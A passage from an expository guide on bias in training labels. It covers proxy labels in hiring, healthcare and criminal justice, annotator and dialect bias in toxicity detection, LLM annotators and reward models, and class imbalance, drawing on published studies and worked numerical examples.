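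Dastin's article doesn't establish that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. The models looked for patterns in ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but Dastin does not report what label each résumé had. Past decisions could be to blame if the label was whether Amazon hired the person, but the shortage of women could explain the result if the models only looked for résumés that resembled earlier ones. It is also unclear whether the tool harmed anyone, because Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates but did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random.

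An employer can avoid using hiring decisions as labels by predicting job performance instead. But Barocas and Selbst point out that supervisors may also undervalue some employees, for instance by rating disabled workers lower than others who perform equally well. The employer still has to decide what counts as a good employee, and different reasonable definitions can favor different groups.

### Medical costs in place of illness

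The best-documented case of a misleading proxy label comes from American hospitals. Many run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places in these programs are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for the program, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

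The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had $5,147 in costs the following year and white patients had $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

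Patients with equal costs could be unequally sick because the hospital system spent less on Black patients at the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Suppose two patients have the same four conditions, and one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, and that patient may not get a place in the program.

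Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. A simple comparison of average spending would not have revealed this, because Black patients had more illnesses and so cost more overall ($8,442 compared with $7,540 for white patients).

All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transportation, work, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

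To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows whom each model put in the top 3%.

| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
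| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The better label depends on the program's purpose, and predicting costs had some justification because hospitals run these programs partly to save money. But the programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and a model that predicted emergency and hospital costs also selected many more Black patients.

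The study's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, from a different calculation. The researchers took the original algorithm's selections and replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This estimates the effect of removing the gap in illness at the cutoff, whereas the 26.7% comes from an actual model with a new label.

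A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because doctors can only record the illnesses they find. If Black patients get less care, the count may understate their illness too. But laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the finding doesn't depend only on diagnoses.

Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

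When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then began working on a better label for a future version of the software. The 84% reduction comes from a test on the company's records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients hospitals later enrolled.

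### Re-arrest in place of reoffending

Hospitals can switch to a label that is closer to illness, but courts have no comparable option because no official record covers crimes that nobody reports or solves. Developers of criminal risk scores therefore use later arrests or convictions as labels.

As with the police records of drug crime, a model that predicts re-arrest can rate people in a heavily patrolled district as riskier than people elsewhere who reoffend just as often. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes the bias of COMPAS to this choice of label. If that is right, the bias comes from a human decision to treat re-arrest as reoffending, rather than from the algorithm.

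One response is to predict only arrests for violent crimes, because police have less discretion over those than over drug or traffic offenses. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this approach using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white.

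Within each state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For assault and robbery, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mostly because departments that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that those departments may put fewer resources into less serious crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

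Re-arrest can overstate one group's offending for drug crimes and understate it for assaults, so no single correction would work for every offense. Arrest rates also varied greatly by place and type of crime, so a model trained on arrests could, for example, severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders. The study covers only crimes known to the police, so it can't show how large the errors are.

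Testing a risk score against arrests can hide the problem. Researchers often compare people with similar arrest records, but they may have committed very different numbers of offenses. If police make an arrest for one offense in five in one area and one in ten in another, four arrests represent about 20 offenses in the first and 40 in the second. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes this kind of conversion from arrests to offenses for people with arrest records in Harris County, using arrest rates estimated from national surveys.

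When the arrest rates are unknown, analysts can test a range of assumptions about them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS and for a tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data, by varying a parameter for how much the gap between re-arrest and reoffending differs by race. This shows which conclusions about fairness depend on trusting the label, but not which assumption is true.

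### When a quarter of the successes have the wrong label

We can use the invented employer's applicants to see how much mislabeling it takes to change a model's decisions. Half of the 1,800 applicants in group B would succeed in the job. Suppose the data include all 1,800, but prejudiced managers recorded a random share of the successes as failures. Group A's labels are correct.

| Group B's successes mislabeled | Strong record, labeled success | Strong record, labeled failure | Weak record, labeled success | Weak record, labeled failure |
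|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 20% | 480 | 420 | 240 | 660 |
| 30% | 420 | 480 | 210 | 690 |

When 30% of the successes have the wrong label, more applicants are labeled failures than successes, even among those with strong records. As when successes were missing, a model that can tell the groups apart will reject everyone in group B, while one that can't will still accept applicants with strong records.

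In Blum and Stangl's model, let ν be the share of group B's successes that managers mislabel. As before, η is the share of people whose true outcome differs from what the best rule predicts. Training leads to the rejection of the whole group once

(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) < η

Here η is one third, so the tipping point is 25%. If η were one tenth, it would be about 44%. When successes were missing from the data instead of mislabeled, more than half of them had to disappear before the rule changed. Mislabeling has a stronger effect because each wrong label removes a success and also adds a failure.

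When test labels are faulty, high accuracy does not reveal the problem. The next table shows the accuracy of two rules across all 9,000 applicants when managers mislabel 30% of group B's successes.

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong records in both groups | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| Accept strong records in group A, reject all of group B | 66.3% | 63.3% |

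A developer who chose the rule with the higher test accuracy would choose the wrong one. Results for each group would give some warning, since the chosen rule predicts success for none of the 630 people in group B who are labeled successful. But this warning depends on the label errors being random. If the errors followed a pattern the model could learn, even the true positive rates might look equal, as in the earlier example of raters who overlooked qualified women.

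Because of the tipping point, a model can also be much fairer or much less fair than the managers. If they mislabel 20% of group B's successes, the model still accepts strong applicants from both groups, so the prejudice doesn't affect its decisions. If they mislabel 30%, it rejects everyone in group B. But if the employer has few places and ranks applicants by score, mislabeling hurts group B even below the tipping point. At 20%, group B's strong applicants would score 53% and group A's 67%, so all of group A's strong applicants would rank ahead of group B's.

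### How a model can reverse its trainers' prejudice

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that more prejudice among managers can even make a model more favorable to the group they dislike. Suppose the applicants in groups A and B have identical résumés. Half of each group interview well, and 80% of those would succeed in the job. The other half interview badly, and 40% of those would succeed. Managers hire everyone in group A but only those who interview well in group B, and nobody records how the interviews went.

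| What the model learns to predict | Whose records it uses | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People hired | 60% | 80% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Being hired and succeeding | All applicants | 60% | 40% |

The true chance of success is 60% in both groups. A model trained only on people the managers hired overestimates group B's chance, because its members had to be better to get the job. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If the label is the hiring decision, or if the developer counts everyone the managers rejected as a failure, the model instead inherits the managers' prejudice against group B.

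Rambachan and Roth tested the argument on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They removed some searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice against Black people, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier. Models that predicted whether officers would search someone, or whether they would both search and find contraband, put more Black people in that half.

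Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar argument less formally in 2018, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Other research supports the idea that a model could improve on human decisions. According to Rambachan and Roth, Kleinberg's work on bail suggests that even experienced judges can't predict reoffending accurately. Bo Cowgill has shown that a model can do better than people whose decisions are inconsistent enough.

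Bias reversal requires that the managers know something useful that isn't in the data. If interviews revealed nothing about job performance, the people hired from group B would be no better than those from group A. The managers' prejudice must also lead them to hold one group to a higher standard, and the results may differ if they misjudge people because of stereotypes. The model must be able to identify the group, at least through other features. Otherwise, the gap between groups can grow or shrink.

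The hardest condition to meet is that the label be accurate. In hiring, the managers who set a higher bar for group B may also rate the people they hire. If they recorded 30% of group B's successes as failures, the group's recorded success rate among those hired would fall from 80% to 56%, below group A's 60%, and the reversal would disappear. The argument therefore applies best to outcomes that don't depend on the decision maker's opinion, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

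A prediction can be more favorable without being more accurate. An employer who trusted the 80% figure would overestimate how likely its hires from group B were to succeed. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the two kinds of hiring model and finds that beyond a certain level of prejudice, an employer does better with the model that inherits the prejudice.

Rambachan and Roth show how a model's predictions change as the people who produced the data become more prejudiced, but they also do not claim that a model with reversed bias is fair. Deciding whether to replace a panel with a model requires comparing the two on the same applicants. The model is easier to test, because Collier could change the sex and race on an application and see a new score immediately, whereas a panel that has already assessed an applicant cannot reassess them afresh.

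### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

When a label is a proxy for the true outcome, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the label while making its predictions of the true outcome worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. This can happen when developers give a model every available feature, as they often do, on the theory that training will ignore any that don't help.

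Two people have four past arrests each. The first is from the area where police make an arrest for one offense in five, and the second is from the area where they do so for one in ten, so they have committed about 20 and 40 offenses. If the average person in the data has committed 10, and people's future offending falls halfway between their own past and that average, the first person will commit 15 more offenses and the second 25. But the first has 3 expected arrests and the second 2.5.

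A model that uses where the two people live will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and a court that treats the prediction as a measure of offending will detain the wrong one. A model given only their past arrests will rate them equally, which is still inaccurate but closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Leave Z out if

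Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

Sometimes, among people who are alike in their other features, a higher value of a feature Z goes with more of the label but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. In that case, leaving Z out will not increase the average squared error on the true outcome, provided that the model's predictions change linearly with Z. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to any of the features, adding features is still safe.

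A simulation tested the idea using 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, it generated those outcomes under different assumptions. Leaving out the area of arrest gave better predictions when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it gave better predictions when people from those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulation can't show which assumption is correct for that county.

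The hospital data allow a firmer test because they record both costs and later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs, one on 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. However many places the program had, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

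Removing features can therefore reduce the harm when a developer has to keep a biased label, but the effect is different when the label is accurate. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors of which employees would quit. It dropped the feature because distance can be closely related to race. Quitting is easy to record correctly, so Evolv probably lost some accuracy, whereas the hospital model became both more accurate about illness and less skewed by race.

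Developers can't apply the rule from the training set alone, because they can calculate how a feature relates to the label but not how it relates to an outcome that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people. Even if that group is too small to train a model, it may be large enough to show which features to leave out.

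## Checking who annotated the data, and how

Some training labels come from records kept for other purposes, such as hospital costs and police arrests. There is no official record of which social media posts are abusive, so developers pay people to read and label them. If most of these annotators misread a certain kind of post in the same way, a model trained on their labels will learn the misreading.

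To check labels for bias, a developer needs to know who the annotators were, what question they answered, and what happened when they disagreed. Most of the evidence comes from toxic-language detection, where models flag insults, threats and hate speech so that a website can hide or remove them. Errors can silence people who wrote nothing toxic or leave others exposed to abuse.

### From five judgments to one label

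In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday." *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

Training data can lead to such a result when the sentence goes through a typical annotation project. A company posts the task on a crowdsourcing site, and five people accept it. They must decide whether a comment is rude enough to make people leave a discussion, but they see only its text, not who wrote it or the rest of the conversation. Two of them know the dialect and choose "harmless", while the other three notice a swear word and choose "toxic". The company takes a majority vote, records "toxic" and discards the individual answers.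 In training, this label counts as much as one that all five people chose.

Voting works well when mistakes are random. If each annotator has a 20% chance of misreading a post, a majority of five will be wrong 6% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, and with 15 annotators that rises to 79%. The next table assumes that people who know the dialect mislabel harmless posts in it 10% of the time and that other people do so 60% of the time.

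| Annotators out of five who know the dialect | Chance that the vote mislabels a harmless post |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 11% |

If 13% of the available annotators know the dialect, about half of all randomly chosen panels will include none of them, and only about 2% will include three or more.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence

Developers usually judge the quality of labels by how often annotators agree. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

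κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts, of which 40 are abusive and 60 are harmless, and 20 of the harmless posts are in African American English. Both annotators mark those 20 as abusive and label the rest correctly. They agree on every post, so kappa is 1, although a fifth of their labels are wrong. A third annotator who gets everything right would agree with each of them on only 80 posts, for a kappa of 0.62. Dropping annotators with low agreement would therefore remove the only one who labeled every post correctly.

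Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a more general account. They write a label as a sum:

label = true answer + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + momentary error

Asking the same annotator twice can reveal momentary errors, such as those due to fatigue, and comparing annotators can reveal lasting tendencies, such as those due to a lack of medical knowledge. But the true answer and the item's difficulty are the same for every annotator, so the labels alone show only their combined effect. Detecting a misreading that every annotator shares therefore requires evidence from outside the group.

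Chew and colleagues also offer a version for subjective tasks, in which each annotator can have a different true answer. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a crude joke is offensive, but someone who reads "his ass" as an insult in the sentence above has misunderstood it.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train toxicity models. Crowd workers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other, with at least three people judging each. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect using a model that had learned which words were typical of places with many Black or white residents. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to have the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

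These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The tweets in the smaller collection came from a search for terms on a list of hate speech, and that search could have picked out unusually crude tweets in the dialect.

The researchers then trained a model on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the model trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. If a word appears mostly in tweets labeled offensive, a model learns to treat it as a sign of offense, and then also flags harmless tweets that contain it. Comparing accuracy would have hidden this gap, because the model was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Presumably, so many of the African American English tweets in the test data were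 labeled offensive that flagging most of them usually matched the label.

The same model showed this pattern on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, giving those in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. When the researchers grouped tweets by authors' self-reported race instead of dialect, the ratio between the groups was about 1.5. Both comparisons assume that neither group's tweets are actually more offensive on average.

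Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test on five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a simple model on each and applied it to tweets by people who mostly wrote in Black-aligned or white-aligned English.

| Who labeled the training data | What the model flagged | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
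|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowd workers, 2017 | Offensive language | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers, 2018 | Abuse | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

When the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, most of the gaps narrowed but did not disappear, so the frequency of certain words explains only part of the difference. The activists' dataset is a reason not to rely on expertise in general, because people who know a great deal about sexism may still not know the dialect.

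### Telling annotators about the dialect

The best evidence that annotators contribute to the problem is an experiment in which Sap and colleagues varied what annotators were told. Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five judgments per tweet in each of three versions of the task. One version gave no information about dialect, another gave the tweet's likely dialect, and the third asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

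| What annotators considered | Could offend someone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The same tweets received almost 30% fewer "yes" answers to the first question when annotators thought about the author's race. Every difference from the text-only version was significant except the effect of dialect information on annotators' own reactions.

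The experiment shows that a line of context can change labels, but not that the new labels were right. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) adds that such prompts sometimes encourage annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. For example, a worker who associates Black authors with aggression might become harsher.

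### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

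People who scored high on that set tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). They also tended to rate the posts in African American English as more racist, but this correlation was only 0.09. Squaring the correlations shows that the beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the dialect posts. The beliefs therefore predicted whether participants would overlook abuse much better than whether they would wrongly condemn dialect posts.

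White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, though the researchers had expected white annotators to find them more offensive. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, political conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive. Some of these posts contained swear words and reclaimed slurs, so the set was closer to what moderators see.

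### Whether current systems still have the gap

Current moderation models still have trouble telling harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems, including two recent models built to screen messages for chatbots and websites, on pairs of such messages in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system told them apart less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters.

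It is less clear whether the gap for African American English has narrowed. The usual figures date from 2019. Sabadin and colleagues cite them too, but their own tests compared languages, not dialects of English. They also cite a 2021 test of four English-language models that is relevant to the cause of the gap. The models correctly classified almost all harmless swearing but only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Models can learn to recognize harmless swearing because it is common enough in training data, while friendly uses of a slur are mostly confined to particular communities.

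A developer who tests a newer system should count missed abuse as well as false alarms. A system that barely works in a language may rarely flag anything, which leaves that language's speakers unprotected even though the low number of false alarms makes the system appear to treat them well.

### How much the annotator matters

Some research suggests that annotators' backgrounds affect labels much less than the text does. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analyzed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had judged as sexist or not. Differences between tweets were by far the largest source of variation in the labels. Gender and age had no significant effect, but some other characteristics did. For instance, the odds of an annotator living in Africa calling a tweet sexist were only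 about 0.06 times those of a comparable European.

The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes 8% of the variation to demographics. The body describes the 8% as demographics and residual error together, and the published variances suggest that it is all residual error. These variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language. Models of this type conventionally have a residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets then account for 79%, annotators for 13%, language for 1% and the residual for 8%. The 13% is variation between individual annotators that remains after accounting for their demographics.

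The main finding still holds, but it doesn't rule out serious bias. Most tweets are easy to classify, so they will dominate any such calculation even if annotators are badly biased about the few that are hard. And if nearly everyone misreads a tweet the same way, the calculation will attribute their shared error to the tweet's content.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared how African Americans, LGBTQ Americans and a control group of people who were neither rated 25,500 comments from news sites. Five people from each group rated each comment. The African American and control groups did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the comments overall, but the African American group was more likely to see threats and attacks on identity, and less likely to see insults.

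The groups' overall averages were similar, but they disagreed in both directions on individual comments. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control groups' average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. The study may understate the differences, because applicants had to pass a test that explained their wrong answers, which could have taught everyone to apply the definitions the same way. The study also selected comments for the groups they mentioned rather than for their dialect.

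### Recruiting for knowledge

Recruiting more Black annotators is an unreliable way to correct labels for African American English. Not every Black American uses the dialect, some people of other races do, and race by itself did not predict how annotators rated it. It makes more sense to ask applicants what sample posts in the dialect mean and recruit those who know.

Recruiting annotators by demographic group is more useful when the question is how members of a group react to comments about them. The developer should then keep each group's ratings separate. If a panel of five includes only one member of the targeted group, a majority vote can still discard that member's answer. If two groups disagree in opposite directions on different posts, averaging each group's ratings across posts will make the groups look alike.

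The results of Goyal and colleagues also suggest that a company could have any competent annotator label most posts, and spend its money on people with the relevant knowledge for posts in a particular dialect or about a particular group. It would still need to decide whose judgment counts if knowledgeable people disagree, a choice it can't make from statistics.

### Language models as annotators

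Developers increasingly use language models to label data because they are much cheaper than people, but by default the models' labels match some groups' judgments more closely than others'. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 openly available models with 971 people who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on five-point scales. When the models were given no information about whom to imitate, their ratings were generally closest to those of white, college-educated annotators.

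The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings because averages can mislead. Suppose half of a group rates a comment 1 and the other half rates it 5, while a model puts all its probability on 3. The averages are equal, but nobody in the group gave the model's answer. The researchers' measure counts how far the model's probability would have to move to match the group:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps moved) / 4

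In this example all the probability must move two steps, so the similarity is 0.5. On average, models trained to follow instructions were 0.047 more similar to white annotators than to Black annotators. The gap was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text.

Telling the model to answer as a member of a certain group is not a reliable remedy. For base models, this helped slightly with every group. For instruction-following models, the kind most people use, it improved the match with white annotators and men but worsened it with women and with Black and Asian annotators. The largest loss was on offensiveness, where asking a model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. Asking for a Black woman's view reduced it by 0.087. Larger models did not respond better to such instructions.

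The instructions seem to have triggered stereotypes in the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that demographic instructions rarely helped. With them, one large model's accuracy on Spanish tweets fell from 64% to 58%. But they measured accuracy against the majority's labels, so a model that reproduced a minority's view would have scored lower. Occhipinti and colleagues compared each answer with the ratings of the relevant group, which makes their result more convincing.

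Mohammadi and colleagues had each model answer six times and took a majority vote, to imitate six annotators. This can remove some random variation, but all six answers share that model's biases.

### People who check a model's suggestions

Many companies combine the two methods, with a model suggesting labels and people correcting them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people make these corrections. Its 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a supposed AI reading of the firm's greenhouse gas emissions, and were asked whether the reading was correct. The researchers had planted the errors in the readings.

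Participants with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right number for each suggestion they rejected. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

If annotators did equally badly with a model's mistakes about dialect, they would correct 31 of every 100 wrong suggestions. A majority vote could make this worse. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of correcting an error, a majority would correct it only 18% of the time. The labels would also show high agreement, because everyone had seen the same suggestion.

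Reading emissions tables is very different from judging posts. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. A developer can measure this by having some annotators label a random share of the items before they see the model's suggestions.

### Preference ratings for chat models

Companies that build chatbots also train them on people's opinions. Annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

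P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

This training can make a chatbot almost always produce the kind of answer that a modest majority of annotators prefer. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but 60% of annotators prefer the one in standard English to the one in African American English. Their scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a common form of this training, the odds of producing one answer over the other are multiplied by e^(difference/β), where β determines how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely at first, the chatbot will produce the standard English one 98% of the time. As with majority voting, the other 40% of annotators have almost no influence on the result.

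In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues tested reward models on matching texts in African American English and mainstream white English. On average, the models were about four percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American English texts. They often gave those texts lower scores, and favored replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. Some of the African American English texts were machine translations, so awkward wording may explain part of the difference, though the researchers also used texts written by people.

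The tests don't show whether the annotators caused the reward models' lower scores for the dialect. Reward models start out as language models, which may have been trained on little text in the dialect. The scores also don't show whether the dialect's speakers want a chatbot to use it, so a company would have to ask them.

Preference ratings can also reward style over substance for every group. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an experiment by Tom Hosking and others in which people judged confident-sounding answers more accurate even when they contained just as many errors. They also cite a 2024 study by Hannah Rose Kirk and others that found ratings of the same kind of answer varied substantially with people's age, gender, culture and values.

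### What to check and what it costs

The easiest check is to keep every individual judgment, with an anonymous code for the person who made it. This requires little more than storage, and it lets a developer later find posts that annotators disagreed on and compare groups of annotators. With only the majority label, a developer can't tell a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one.

Recruiting several groups costs more. Goyal and colleagues collected 15 ratings per comment instead of five, which tripled the number of judgments to 382,500. A smaller sample is often enough to find out whether there is a problem. Suppose a developer draws 200 posts in African American English labeled "toxic" and asks three people who know the dialect to judge each one. If they find that 40% are harmless, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. At one minute per judgment and $30 an hour, the work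 would cost $300. The developer should also sample posts labeled harmless, to look for abuse that the annotators missed. Both samples should come only from posts in the dialect, since a random sample of the whole dataset might include very few.

Volunteers can cost even less. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang et al., 2023) collected 16,299 judgments from 1,096 people in 87 countries by offering to show them how their answers compared with other people's. The labels in a dataset about acceptable behavior, for example, correlated more closely with the views of white volunteers (0.73) than with those of Black volunteers (0.61). But only 38 judgments came in per day on average, so at that rate, collecting five on each of 200 posts would take almost four weeks.

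Developers who use somebody else's data depend on what its creators published. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025.

| Detail about the annotation | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
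| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Written guidelines available | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Readers could therefore usually learn where the annotators came from, but not whether they knew the language well or had any training for the task. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where annotators' backgrounds matter most, did not report more overall. Reporting improved over the years, but there was no clear jump after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

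Some of these researchers may have trained their annotators without mentioning it, so the figures measure what papers report, not what researchers did. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched carefully checked human answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.2%). They also searched for papers that mention annotation prominently, so reporting in other papers may be worse.

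Having experts extract the details of 72 tasks and resolve their disagreements took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per task, whereas the language model cost about €3 per task. The researchers could trust the model only because they had also paid experts to do the work on a small sample. A developer who wants a model to label posts can use the same approach. Reporting who annotated a dataset costs far less, since its creators already have most of the information. They need the annotators' consent to publish personal details, and group totals are safer than individual records for sensitive details such as political views.

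## Checking the balance between outcomes

Fraud, cancer and loan default are all uncommon, so a training set can have accurate labels and still contain few examples of what the model has to find. This class imbalance can occur whether or not a group is underrepresented. The table shows four invented training sets of 10,000 people each.

| | Half of people have the outcome | 1% of people have the outcome |
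|---|---|---|
| Groups are equal in size | 2,500 with the outcome in each group | 50 with the outcome in each group |
| Group B is a tenth of the total | 4,500 with the outcome in group A, 500 in group B | 90 with the outcome in group A, 10 in group B |

When a group and an outcome are both rare, the data may contain few examples of them together. If group B has 1,000 members in the data but only ten with the outcome, a model has only those ten examples from which to learn what the outcome looks like in that group. A check should therefore count every combination of group and outcome.

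### How a useless model can be 99% accurate

If 1% of people have a disease, a model that predicts nobody has it will be 99% accurate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a model reached about 97% accuracy on mammography data, but always predicting the more common outcome would have reached 97.68%.

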